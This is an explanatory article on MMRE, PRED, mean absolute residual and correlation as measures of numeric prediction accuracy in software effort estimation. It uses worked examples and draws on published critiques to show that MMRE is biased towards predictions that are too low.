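# MMRE, PRED and correlation as measures of numeric prediction, and what one large error does to each

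## Scoring a model that predicts numbers

MMRE, PRED and correlation measure how well a model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, next week's demand for electricity or the months of work in a building job. Statisticians call this task regression, and people in machine learning often call it numeric prediction. It is harder to score than a task like spam filtering, where the model is right or wrong about each email and a tester can count the mistakes. A model that predicts numbers almost never hits the exact value, so the tester has to decide how bad each miss is and how to combine the misses into one score.

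MMRE, the mean magnitude of relative error, is the average size of the errors after each is divided by the true value. PRED is the share of predictions that are close to the true value. Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true values.

The names MMRE and PRED come from software effort estimation, which predicts how much work a software project will take. Researchers measure effort in person-hours or person-months (the work one person does in a month). *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) cites a 2007 survey that found more than 300 journal papers on predicting cost or effort, and a review of 15 studies that compared formal models with expert judgement. Five studies favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. The way studies score predictions may explain some of this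 disagreement. According to *What accuracy statistics really measure* (Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues, 2001), accuracy measures often contradict each other on the same predictions, which suggests that they measure different things.

### Building a model and testing it

An effort model uses records of finished projects. Each record lists some features of the project, such as its size or its team's experience, and the effort it took. A researcher can fit a line to effort against size. Another method, called estimation by analogy, averages the effort of the few past projects most like the new one.

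A model can reproduce the projects it was built from and still be useless for predicting the next one. So the researcher holds some projects back, uses the model to predict their effort, and compares the predictions with the records. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd, 2025) looks back on a 1997 study by Shepperd and Chris Schofield that did this for 275 projects in nine data sets. They removed one project, predicted its effort from all the others, put it back, and repeated this for every project. Shepperd and MacDonell describe a study on predicting software defects whose results reversed once other researchers kept the held-back cases properly separate.

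The model should also use only what a manager would know at the start. COCOMO, the best-known effort model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981, predicts effort from a program's size in lines of code, adjusted by ratings of the project known as cost drivers. But as Shepperd points out, nobody knows the lines of code until the project is nearly over, so the 1997 study left them out. Independent tests also found that general-purpose models of this kind did very badly outside the setting they came from.

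Most of the evidence on the measures comes from a handful of public data sets, which Bosu and MacDonell (2019), in *Experience*, describe:

- Desharnais holds 81 projects that ten Canadian organisations carried out between 1983 and 1988. Most studies use 77 of them, because four records have gaps.
- NASA93 holds 93 projects from five NASA centres, dating from 1971 to 1987, with COCOMO's cost drivers recorded for each.
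- Telecom1 holds 18 projects to enhance a British telecommunications product, and the number of files is the only feature a manager could use for prediction.

These data sets are old, and they are small enough for a single project to matter. In Telecom1, each project contributes more than 5% of the weight in any average. The sets also contain many unusual projects. Bosu and MacDonell mention an analysis by Lavazza and Morasca in which as many as 57% of the projects in one data set were outliers by the standards of ordinary least-squares regression. Anyone who scores effort models should therefore expect an occasional large error.

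Testing on old records does avoid one problem that live projects have. Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, imagines a software firm that estimates a job at 1,000 hours, fixes its price on that basis, and soon sees that the figure was far too low. The firm may cut corners on robustness or ease of maintenance until the work fits the estimate, which then looks accurate. In a test on completed projects, the model's prediction cannot influence the effort, so the score reflects the model alone.

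### The formulas

A project's actual effort is *a*, its predicted effort is *p*, and the test set contains *n* projects.

The **residual** is the raw error, in the units of the quantity:

residual = a − p

A residual is negative when the model overestimates and positive when it underestimates. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which swaps the signs but doesn't change any of the scores below.

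The **magnitude of relative error**, or MRE, is the size of the residual as a fraction of the actual value:

MRE = |a − p| / a

The bars mean "ignore the sign". If a project was predicted to take 36 person-months and took 40, its MRE is 4/40, or 0.10. The actual value must be greater than zero for the division to work, which is always true of effort.

**MMRE** is the mean of the MREs:

MMRE = (MRE₁ + MRE₂ + … + MREₙ) / n

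A lower MMRE is better, and zero is perfect. Forecasters in other fields call the same measure MAPE, mean absolute percentage error. Jørgensen knows of no field outside software research that uses the name MMRE, and suspects that the separate name helped cut software researchers off from a large literature on forecasting accuracy.

**PRED(25)** is the percentage of projects whose MRE is 25% or less:

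PRED(25) = 100 × k / n, where k is the number of projects with MRE ≤ 0.25

A higher PRED is better. Researchers choose the number in brackets, and PRED(30) is also common. Some papers write both numbers as fractions, so PRED(0.25) = 0.75 means the same as PRED(25) = 75%.

The **mean absolute residual**, or MAR, leaves out the division by the actual value:

MAR = (|a₁ − p₁| + |a₂ − p₂| + … + |aₙ − pₙ|) / n

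The mean absolute residual is in the same unit as the quantity being predicted, such as person-months, so it is hard to interpret alone and can't be compared across data sets. Shepperd and MacDonell acknowledge this drawback but still prefer the measure to MMRE, which they reject because it is biased towards low predictions.

**Pearson's correlation**, r, compares how each series moves around its own mean. With A for the mean of the actual values and P for the mean of the predicted ones:

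r = Σ(a − A)(p − P) / √( Σ(a − A)² × Σ(p − P)² )

Σ means "add up over all the projects". If a project is above average in both series, or below average in both, its product on the top line is positive and raises r. If it is above average in one and below average in the other, the product is negative and lowers r. The bottom line rescales the result so that it always lies between −1 and +1.

Readers of the effort literature can mistake the related symbol R² for the square of r. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025), which still scores its models with MMRE and PRED, lists a "squared correlation coefficient" among its criteria but defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the actual values from their mean. That equals the square of r only in special cases.

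### Ten projects, each off by 10%

A made-up test set of ten projects illustrates the formulas. The projects took 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 person-months. A model's prediction for each was off by exactly 10%, too high for the odd-numbered projects and too low for the even-numbered ones. The last three columns give the values needed for the correlation. The mean is 55 for the actual values and 54.5 for the predicted values.

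| Project | Actual (a) | Predicted (p) | Residual | MRE | a − 55 | p − 54.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0.10 | −45 | −43.5 | 1,957.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | +2 | 0.10 | −35 | −36.5 | 1,277.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | −3 | 0.10 | −25 | −21.5 | 537.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | +4 | 0.10 | −15 | −18.5 | 277.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | −5 | 0.10 | −5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 54 | +6 | 0.10 | +5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
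| 7 | 70 | 77 | −7 | 0.10 | +15 | +22.5 | 337.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 72 | +8 | 0.10 | +25 | +17.5 | 437.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 99 | −9 | 0.10 | +35 | +44.5 | 1,557.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | +10 | 0.10 | +45 | +35.5 | 1,597.5 |

The ten MREs add up to 1.00, and dividing by ten gives an MMRE of 0.10. All ten are below 0.25, so k is 10 and PRED(25) is 100%.

The absolute residuals are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which sum to 55, so the MAR over the ten projects is 5.5 person-months. The MRE is the same for every project, but the absolute residuals grow tenfold from the first project to the last, so the two averages weight the projects differently. Project 10 accounts for a tenth of the MMRE and nearly a fifth of the MAR.

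For the correlation, the products in the last column add up to 7,975. The squares of the a − 55 column add up to 8,250, and the squares of the p − 54.5 column to 8,082.5. The square root of the product of those two sums is about 8,166, and 7,975 divided by 8,166 is 0.977, or 0.98 after rounding. The correlation is below 1 because the predictions zigzag around the actual values. They even put projects 5 and 6 in the wrong order, with 55 person-months for the smaller and 54 for the larger.

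The model starts with an MMRE of 0.10, a PRED(25) of 100%, a correlation of 0.98 and a MAR of 5.5 person-months. Real effort models do much worse. Kitchenham and colleagues fitted three regression models to the Desharnais projects and got MMREs between 0.60 and 0.70, with a PRED(25) of 37% for one model and 42% for the other two. They scored the models on the same projects they had used to build them, which should give better scores than new projects would.

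### Where the measures and their pass marks came from

Software researchers got MMRE and PRED from Samuel Conte, Hubert Dunsmore and Vincent Shen. Jørgensen traces both measures to an article the three published in 1985, while Kitchenham and colleagues credit the three's 1986 book with defining MMRE. Kitchenham and colleagues also say that almost the whole software metrics community has relied on MMRE since the three publicised it. By the custom that came with these measures, a good model has an MMRE of at most 0.25 and a PRED(25) of at least 75%.

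Jørgensen looked in the 1985 article for support for these numbers and found neither a study nor an argument. The closest thing was a remark that most researchers had settled on 75% as an acceptable PRED(25), with no indication of who they were or why they chose it. Jørgensen also gives the MMRE threshold as 0.2, while Kitchenham and colleagues give 0.25, so the literature does not agree on the standard. Jørgensen searched the article but not the book, so some doubt remains. But Kitchenham and colleagues, who do cite the book, also call the values arbitrary, and Shepperd says much the same of the 25% threshold in PRED.

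The two marks are not equally strict either. Kitchenham and colleagues show that if relative errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, MMRE is about 0.8 of the curve's standard deviation. A model that just meets the MMRE mark would then have a standard deviation of about 0.31, and under 60% of its predictions would fall within 25% of the actual value, well short of the 75% that the PRED mark requires. To reach 75%, it would need an MMRE of about 0.17. Real errors do not follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures are rough.

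The thresholds stayed in use despite this criticism. *Investigating Effort Prediction of Software Projects on the ISBSG Dataset* (2012) gives them as the "acceptable" values, eleven years after Kitchenham and colleagues called them arbitrary. Habit also kept the measures themselves in use. Shepperd writes that the 1997 study used MMRE and PRED(25), despite known problems, because other researchers did. He now considers that a weak reason, which can leave a field "mired in the past".

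Jørgensen thinks no fixed threshold can work, because what counts as acceptable depends partly on how accurate the alternatives are. An MMRE of 0.40 might be very good if every other method gets 0.90. Shepperd and MacDonell use random guessing as a crude alternative. For each project, they pick one of the other projects at random and use its actual effort as the prediction. In the ten-project example, this gives an average MAR of 36.7 person-months, against the model's 5.5. Published models do not always beat random guessing. Shepperd and MacDonell went back to a study that had reported one of two methods as better than the other on 16 telecoms projects. They found MARs of 331.6 and 291.6, both worse than the 283.0 that random guessing typically gave.

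A baseline of this kind can show whether a model predicts at all, but not which measure to trust when two models both beat guessing and the measures rank them differently. Tim Menzies and colleagues, who combined several measures to choose between effort models in 2006, wrote that such measures "address subtly different issues". In their example, a single large mistake can skew MMRE and leave PRED unaffected. Because MMRE is an average, one enormous MRE can raise it without limit. PRED counts the predictions that fall within 25% of the actual value, so a prediction already outside that band can get worse without changing the count. Since effort data include many unusual projects, the choice of measure can decide which model looks better.

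## What MMRE measures

MMRE differs from MAR only in dividing each error by the actual value, and most of its behaviour follows from this. The division removes the units. Recording effort in hours instead of months, for example, multiplies the error and the actual value by the same factor, so the MRE stays the same. A researcher can therefore compare MMREs for person-hours and person-months, or even for house prices and electricity demand.

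Because of the division, errors of the same proportion also count equally, so a miss of 1 month on a 10-month project counts as much as a miss of 10 months on a 100-month project. This often makes sense. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, gives the example of population counts, where an error of 500 people is serious for a place of 1,000 and trivial for a place of a million. According to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, relative error is especially relevant when the scatter in the data grows with the size of the values.

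### Small actual values dominate the average

The drawback is that misses of the same size count very differently depending on the size of the project. Suppose a second model misses every project in the ten-project example by exactly 5 person-months. Its MAR is 5.0, a little better than the first model's 5.5. But its MRE is 0.50 on the 10-month project and 0.05 on the 100-month project, and its MMRE is 0.146, against 0.10 for the first model. The smallest project contributes 34% of that score. The three smallest contribute 63%, but make up only 11% of the total effort.

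Coleman shows how far this can go with two made-up sets of population predictions for six areas:

| Actual population | Error, set 1 | Error, set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 50,000 | 1,000 (2%) | 500 (1%) |
| 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 50 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
| 100 | 2 (2%) | 10 (10%) |

Set 2 has half the error of set 1 in five areas and is off by 8 more people in the smallest. Its errors add up to 1,670 people, against 3,322 for set 1. But its mean percentage error is 2.5%, against 2% for set 1, so anyone choosing by MMRE would choose set 1, which has about twice the total error.

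Coleman wants a score between the absolute residual and the MRE, in which a given percentage error counts for more when the actual value is larger. One way to get it is to multiply the absolute residual by the actual value raised to a power q, where a q of 0 gives the plain residual and a q of −1 gives the MRE. Coleman mentions that someone apparently proposed −1/2 for judging the US Census Bureau's estimates of income and poverty in small areas, which means dividing by the square root of the actual value. Under that rule, a 10% miss scores 1.0 on a 100-month project and 0.32 on a 10-month project. The right q depends on how much the user minds errors on small cases, not on any statistical rule. Anyone who reports MMRE has chosen −1, usually without noticing.

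The same effect occurs in real data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) scores predictions of demand for shared bicycles in Seoul. An error of about 14 bicycles may be minor when the system is busy, but it is a much larger percentage of demand in quiet periods, so those periods dominate the percentage error.

MMRE breaks down when an actual value is zero. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses an example in which a model has a constant error of 1 on ten values. Its relative error was 0.005 where the actual value was 200, and 2.0 where it was 0.5. The mean relative error was 0.432 when the one actual value of zero was left out. When it was included, the widely used software library scikit-learn, which replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, returned 450 trillion.

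Dropping the cases where the actual value is zero is not always possible either. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares forecasting methods on eight simulated processes, one of them intermittent, meaning that the quantity is zero in some periods. Every series from that process contained a zero, so the comparison by percentage error excluded the whole process, which was the one on which the other error measures disagreed most. Effort is never zero, but the number of defects in a piece of software often is, so MMRE works poorly for defect counts.

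### Does MRE depend on project size?

MMRE has no units, so it can be used to compare models tested on different data sets, but the comparison is fair only if MRE does not change systematically with project size. The model that always misses by 5 months does not meet this condition. Its MMRE is 0.228 on the five smallest projects in the example and 0.065 on the five largest. A researcher who had only the large projects would report a score more than three times as good for the same model making the same errors.

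Stensrud, Foss and colleagues (2003), in *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size*, point out that nobody else had checked this condition on real projects. In two earlier conference studies, they plotted MRE against actual effort for five data sets (Albrecht, Kemerer, Finnish, DMR and Accenture-ERP) and found that larger projects tended to have smaller MREs. In 2003 they plotted MRE against predicted effort for the same data sets, and the results suggested that MRE and project size were uncorrelated.

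Four invented projects are enough to produce both results. A model predicts 40 person-months for two of them and 60 for the other two. In each pair, one project takes half the predicted effort and the other takes double.

| Predicted | Actual | MRE |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.5 |

Sorted by predicted effort, the two pairs have the same average MRE, 0.75, and the correlation between MRE and size is zero. Sorted by actual effort, the two smallest projects have an MRE of 1.0, the two largest have 0.5, and the correlation is −0.93. The model is no better at large projects. Some projects count as small in the second sorting because they took less work than the model predicted, and that low actual effort is also the denominator of their MRE, which raises it.

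Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found the same dependence on the choice of axis in research on cost overruns. Studies that measured project size by actual cost reported that percentage overruns rise with size, while those that used estimated cost reported that they fall or stay level. Jørgensen and colleagues attributed the pattern partly to a statistical artifact that appears whenever estimated and actual cost are imperfectly correlated, and concluded that the observational studies provide no reliable evidence of a bias related to size. They put more trust in controlled experiments, where people underestimated more as the tasks grew, but those experiments covered only small tasks.

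So the earlier finding that MRE falls as projects grow is poor evidence that large projects are easier to predict. The 2003 result is the better guide, since predicted effort is the only size a manager knows in advance. It does not prove that MRE and size are unrelated, because a modest trend could easily go undetected in a few small data sets. Coleman expects relative error to shrink as the actual value grows in data such as population counts, and a model that makes the same absolute error on every project will show this pattern in any field. The artifact can mislead a researcher who sorts finished projects into small and large by actual effort. In the four-project table, the "large" half would have an MMRE of 0.5 and the "small" half 1.0.

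Stensrud and colleagues call a flat relationship between MRE and project size a necessary but not sufficient condition for comparing MMREs across data sets. For example, a model that ignores every feature of a project and always predicts 55 person-months, the mean of the ten-project example, has an MMRE of 0.90 on those projects. On ten projects that took 91, 92, 93 and so on up to 100 person-months, a model that always predicts 95 has an MMRE of 0.026, about a tenth of the customary pass mark of 0.25. The second data set is easier to predict because its projects all took about the same effort. Comparing MMREs from two data sets is therefore of little use unless each comes with the score of a crude baseline on the same projects.

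### MMRE and the spread of z

Kitchenham and colleagues object to MMRE on different grounds. They argue that it does not measure accuracy at all. Their argument starts from z, the predicted value divided by the actual value, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, above 1 for an overestimate and below 1 for an underestimate. The MRE is a simple function of z:

MRE = |a − p| / a = |1 − p/a| = |z − 1|

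MMRE is therefore the average distance of z from 1. If z follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and standard deviation σ, this average tends to about 0.8σ as the sample grows, the same factor that showed the two pass marks to be unequal. The calculation adds up every possible distance x, weighted by how likely it is, and doubles the result to cover both sides of the curve:

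average distance = 2 × ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = 2σ / √(2π) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Kitchenham and colleagues conclude that MMRE estimates the spread of z and should not be called a measure of accuracy. (A worked example in their paper applies the formula backwards, giving a standard deviation of 0.40 for an MMRE of 0.5. The correct figure is 0.63.) They prefer z itself as the indicator of accuracy, because it has a known best value and shows whether the model predicts too high or too low.

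The conclusion depends on two premises, that z is normal and that its mean is 1, and effort data tend to violate both.

Kitchenham and colleagues reason that z averages 1 if the predictions are unbiased, but errors that cancel out in person-months need not cancel out as ratios. If a model predicts 20 person-months for a project that takes 10, and 90 for a project that takes 100, the residuals are −10 and +10, which average zero. The values of z are 2.0 and 0.9, which average 1.45. In the paper's own data, an ordinary least-squares line fitted to the Desharnais projects had residuals that averaged zero, as the method guarantees, but its z averaged 1.46. The standard deviation of z was 1.29, for which the formula gives an MMRE of 1.03, but the actual MMRE was 0.70.

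The assumption that z is normally distributed is also doubtful. z can't fall below zero unless the model predicts negative effort, and it has no upper limit. A normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.29 would put 22% of z values below zero. Kitchenham and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that z must by definition be skewed, with a longer tail on the high side. In the ten-project example, five values of z are 1.1 and five are 0.9, which is symmetric. But z can only be symmetric around 1 if no prediction is more than double the actual value, and effort models often exceed that limit. The normal curve is a fair approximation for a very accurate model, and it gets worse as the errors grow.

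When z is skewed, the formula no longer converts MMRE into a standard deviation, even if the mean is exactly 1. For example, if nine projects have a z of 0.8 and one has a z of 2.8, the mean of z is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.6. The formula gives an MMRE of 0.48, but the real MMRE is 0.36. A normal distribution would also mean that the model overestimated about half of the projects, but the model underestimated nine of the ten.

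MMRE depends on more than the spread of z. Suppose a model predicts exactly twice the actual effort of every project. Then z is always 2 and its standard deviation is zero, but every MRE is 1, so the MMRE is 1. Halving every prediction would make the model perfect. Kitchenham and colleagues note that a model whose predictions are consistently far too high or too low can have a very large MMRE and a tiny standard deviation, and that a simple adjustment might make it the best model available.

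MMRE combines how far the average of z, the ratio of predicted to actual effort, is from 1 with how much z varies. It measures accuracy in the ordinary sense, since it is zero only when every prediction is exactly right, but it doesn't show whether a model should be rescaled or replaced. The average of z isn't enough on its own either, because predictions of 10% and 190% of the actual effort give an average of 1 even though both are far off. Kitchenham and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the mean or median of z as well as MMRE.

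### Dividing by the predicted value

Kitchenham and colleagues also think that MMRE has the wrong denominator. A manager planning a project has a prediction and wants to know how far the actual effort might stray from it, so the useful figure is the error as a fraction of the prediction. This is the magnitude of error relative to the estimate, or MER:

MER = |a − p| / p

They call its mean EMMRE, for "estimation MMRE". The change also matches the usual practice in statistics of plotting residuals against predicted values. Switching to such a plot removed the trend with project size in the 2003 study.

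A manager can apply MER directly to a prediction. If a model predicts 40 months and its errors are at most 25% of the prediction, the project will take between 30 and 50 months. If the errors are at most 25% of the actual value, the manager has to divide 40 by 1.25 and by 0.75, which gives a range of 32 to about 53 months.

The choice between MMRE and mean MER hardly matters when errors are small. In the ten-project example, MMRE is 0.100 and mean MER is 0.101. The choice matters a great deal when errors are large. Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999) showed this in *Assessing Prediction Systems*, using data on 33 projects from Belady and Lehman (1979). They fitted a line to effort against program size in three ways: by least squares, by a robust method that gives unusual projects little or no weight, and by median regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. They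 scored each line on the projects used to fit it.

| Method | MMRE | Mean MER | Mean z | Mean of actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.42 | 0.65 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
| Robust | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Median regression | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.59 |

Least squares has the worst MMRE and the best mean MER because it overestimated most of the projects, some of them severely. MRE divides the error by the actual value and MER divides it by the estimate, so an overestimate has a larger MRE than MER. The gap was much larger on simulated data in the same paper. For a skewed set of 31 projects with no added outliers, the least-squares line had an MMRE of 31.0 and a mean MER of 0.43, probably because a few of the simulated projects had actual values close to zero.

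Dividing by the prediction has its own drawbacks. MRE divides every model's error on a project by the same actual value, but with MER the denominator differs between models, so two models can miss a project by the same amount and get different scores. MER is also undefined when the prediction is zero, and a fitted line can predict zero or even negative effort for a small project. A more serious problem is that an overestimate always has a MER below 1. If a model predicts 1,000 months for a 10-month project, its MRE is 99 and its MER is 0.99. MMRE has the opposite fault, since an underestimate can't have an MRE above 1 unless the prediction is negative, so MMRE tends to favour models that predict too low.

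## Why MMRE favours predictions that are too low

A positive prediction that is too low can't have an MRE above 100%, but one that is too high can have an MRE of any size. In Shepperd and MacDonell's example, a model predicts 100 for a project that takes 10, and 10 for a project that takes 100. Both predictions miss by 90 units and by a factor of ten, but the first has an MRE of 900% and the second 90%.

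A model that predicts zero for every project has an MRE of exactly 1 each time, the limit for underestimates, so its MMRE is 1. Any model with a higher MMRE, such as the least-squares line fitted to the Belady and Lehman projects (1.42), therefore scores worse than one that predicts no work at all.

The bias also affects accurate models. In the ten-project example, multiplying all of the model's predictions by 10/11 makes the five overestimates exactly right and leaves the other five 18% too low. The MMRE falls from 0.100 to 0.091. Multiplying by 10/9 instead makes the five underestimates exactly right and leaves the others 22% too high, and the MMRE rises to 0.111. Tuning this model on MMRE would therefore cut its predictions by 9%, lowering their total from 545 person-months, already slightly below the actual 550, to 495.

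MMRE gives overestimates larger scores, and a larger score is worse, so a researcher who picks the model with the lowest MMRE will tend to pick one that predicts too low. Writers sometimes get this backwards and take the larger scores to mean that MMRE is biased towards overestimates.

### The prediction with the lowest expected MRE

Suppose a model has to predict the same number for all ten projects in the example. Raising that number by one month adds 1/a to the MRE of every project that took less than the number, and subtracts 1/a from the MRE of every project that took more. MMRE is lowest when the sum of 1/a over the projects below the number balances the sum over the projects above it.

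For the ten projects, the values of 1/a are 0.100, 0.050, 0.033, 0.025 and so on down to 0.010, and they add up to 0.293. The first two add up to 0.150, more than half of that. The constant prediction with the lowest MMRE is therefore 20 person-months, although eight of the ten projects took more. Its MMRE is 0.61, against 0.90 for predicting the mean of 55. Its MAR is 37.0 person-months, which is worse than the 25.0 for predicting the mean and slightly worse than the 36.7 for random guessing.

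The same argument works for a single project with an uncertain outcome. Let f(y) be the probability density of the outcome, which describes how likely each amount of effort y is. Then

expected MRE = ∫₀^∞ (|y − p| / y) · f(y) dy

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

∫₀^p f(y)/y dy = ∫_p^∞ f(y)/y dy

The best p therefore has equal areas on either side of it under the curve f(y)/y. An ordinary median splits the area under f(y) in half, so the best prediction under MRE is the median after weighting each outcome by 1/y. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls this the (−1)-median, one of a family of weighted medians. Weighting by y gives the best prediction when the error is divided by the predicted value, as in MER, and the ordinary median lies between the two.

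Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, asks for the best single prediction of the product of two dice. The mean product is 12.25, the median is 10, and 6 is one of the two most frequent values. The prediction with the lowest expected MRE is 4, although 28 of the 36 throws give a larger product. MRE divides each error by the actual product y, so the best prediction is the median of the products weighted by 1/y. The 36 values of 1/y add up to 6.0025, and their running sum, starting from the smallest product, first passes half of that at 4.

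Effort has no table of 36 outcomes, so the calculation needs an assumed shape. Jørgensen uses the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of effort follows a bell curve. It fits two familiar facts about effort: it can't fall below zero, and a few projects take far longer than the rest. Call the centre of the bell curve μ and its standard deviation σ. The median effort is then e^μ, and the mean effort is higher, at e^(μ + σ²/2), because of the long tail. Writing x for ln y, the weight 1/y is e^(−x), and

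e^(−x) · e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) is proportional to e^(−(x − (μ − σ²))²/2σ²)

The weighting moves the bell curve down by σ² without changing its width. The best prediction under MMRE is therefore e^(μ − σ²), which is e^(−1.5σ²) times the mean.

With a σ of 0.6, about two thirds of projects take between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median effort. The prediction that minimises expected MMRE is then e^(−0.54), or 0.58, times the mean effort, 42% below it.

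| Prediction | As a share of the mean | Projects that take longer | Expected MMRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effort | 100% | 38% | 0.67 |
| Median effort | 84% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Best for MMRE | 58% | 73% | 0.45 |
| Lower still | 40% | 89% | 0.51 |

Even a prediction of 40% of the mean, which nine projects in ten would exceed, scores better than the median or the mean.

The prediction that minimises expected MMRE falls further below the mean as uncertainty grows. It is 13% below when σ is 0.3, 42% below when σ is 0.6, and 78% below when σ is 1.0. MMRE is therefore fairly harmless for a model whose errors are all small, and most misleading on the data that are hardest to predict.

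Gneiting's simulation is an extreme example. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset, which often comes close to zero. One knows the process that generates the values and always forecasts the true mean. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the average absolute percentage error, expressed as a fraction, was about 258,000 for the forecaster who knew the process, 1.4 million for the optimist and 14,000 for the pessimist. A forecast of 0.0000000001 scored 1.00, far better than any of them. The expected score improves as the forecast gets smaller, so a forecaster who cared only about this measure would forecast a value close to zero every day.

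### A test with a known answer

Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, tested whether MMRE gives the best score to the true model when that model is known. They drew 1,000 samples of 30 projects from a model of effort that they treated as the truth. They then used MMRE, PRED and several other criteria to compare this model with four others, two that predicted too low and two that predicted too high. MMRE did not reliably give the true model the best score.

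The derivation above explains why. For effort with a σ of 0.6, MMRE is lowest when predictions are 42% below the mean, and the rival with the lowest predictions predicted about 41% less than the true model.

We can also estimate roughly how often a sample of 30 projects would mislead a researcher. Suppose that σ is 0.6, the true model predicts the mean, and the rival's predictions are 41% lower on every project. The rival's MRE is then lower by 0.22 on average, and this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.62 across projects. The standard deviation of the average over 30 projects is 0.11. The rival's average advantage is nearly twice that, so the true model would have the lower MMRE in fewer than one sample in twenty. A larger sample would favour the wrong model more consistently.

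MMRE works well for rejecting models that predict too high. Under the same assumptions, a model that predicts 50% too much has an expected MMRE of 1.23, against 0.67 for the true model, so it would rarely score better than the true model in a sample.

This may be why the published claim became weaker. The earlier working paper, *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), stated that MMRE "does not select the best model" and that 15 to 25 years of results "may have misled the entire software engineering discipline". In 2003, Foss and colleagues wrote that MMRE "does not always select the best model" and that their findings cast some doubt on earlier comparisons. The later wording is more accurate, because a past comparison is unsafe if the winning model predicted lower than the losing one, but much less so if it predicted higher.

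Foss and colleagues also gave an example from real projects in the Finnish data set. The model they fitted had an MMRE of 0.79. A copy shifted down to predict less effort had an MMRE of 0.59. The copy looked a quarter better by MMRE, although it contained no new information about the projects.

In *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd report a simulation in which several common accuracy measures, not only MMRE, did not consistently select the better of two linear models. They suspect that unreliable research procedures explain much of the disagreement between effort studies. Their simulation supports this, though it also shows that the habit of testing on a single small sample is partly responsible. MMRE's bias towards low predictions can explain some of the contradictions. On the Telecom1 projects, Shepperd and MacDonell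 found that testing the residuals reversed a published ranking.

### Does the true model deserve to win?

A good objection to the simulation is that the best model depends on how a single-number prediction should summarise the range of possible efforts for each project. Foss and colleagues' true model is best if the prediction should be the mean, but if it should be the (−1)-median, the rival with the lowest predictions is nearly perfect and choosing it by MMRE was correct.

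Gneiting argues that in forecasting generally, the best prediction depends on the scoring measure. The mean is best under squared error, and the median is best under absolute error. Asking someone for a forecast and then scoring it with whatever measure is available is therefore "not a meaningful endeavor". Gneiting recommends either announcing the measure in advance, so that forecasters can tailor their predictions to it, or naming the target, such as the mean, and using a measure under which that target is the best prediction.

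MMRE is a valid measure of how well a model predicts a particular target, which is a number that most outcomes exceed. But hardly anyone wants that target or knows that they have chosen it. Percentage errors are very common outside software. In three surveys of business forecasters published between 1995 and 2007, which Gneiting summarises, between 44% and 52% of respondents used them. Probably few of these forecasters wanted predictions that were usually too low.

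The best argument for MMRE is that, when effort is lognormal, the prediction that minimises expected MRE is also the most likely value, e^(μ − σ²). If managers want that value, MMRE is the right measure. Jørgensen thinks software developers may give the most likely effort when asked for an estimate. In Jørgensen's example project, the mean is 236 work-hours, the median 209 and the most likely value 162, so a developer who estimates 162 also gives the best prediction for MMRE.

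The best prediction under MRE happens to equal the most likely value for a lognormal distribution, but this doesn't hold in general. With the two dice, the most frequent products are 6 and 12, while the best prediction under MRE is 4. Many effort models also don't try to predict the most likely value. Jørgensen points out that ordinary least-squares regression estimates the mean. A researcher who fits a line by least squares and scores it with MMRE is testing it against a different target from the one it was fitted to, and a method that predicts lower will beat the line for that reason alone.

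MAR can also favour predictions that are too low, though less strongly than MMRE. Shepperd and MacDonell call it unbiased, and it treats an error of 90 the same in both directions. But the prediction that minimises expected MAR is the median, which for lognormal effort with a σ of 0.6 is 16% below the mean. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist also beat the forecaster who knew the true mean on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97. Shepperd and MacDonell disregard the direction of errors for their purposes, but accept that it might matter to someone running a portfolio of projects.

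### Four repairs

Researchers have proposed several replacements for MMRE. The table shows what each one changes in the lognormal case with σ = 0.6. It gives the expected score for a model that predicts the mean, one that predicts the median, and one that predicts 42% below the mean. The MdMRE figures are for a large test set. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Mean | Median | 42% below the mean |
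|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| MdMRE | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mean balanced relative error | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Mean size of ln z | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Mean MER | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

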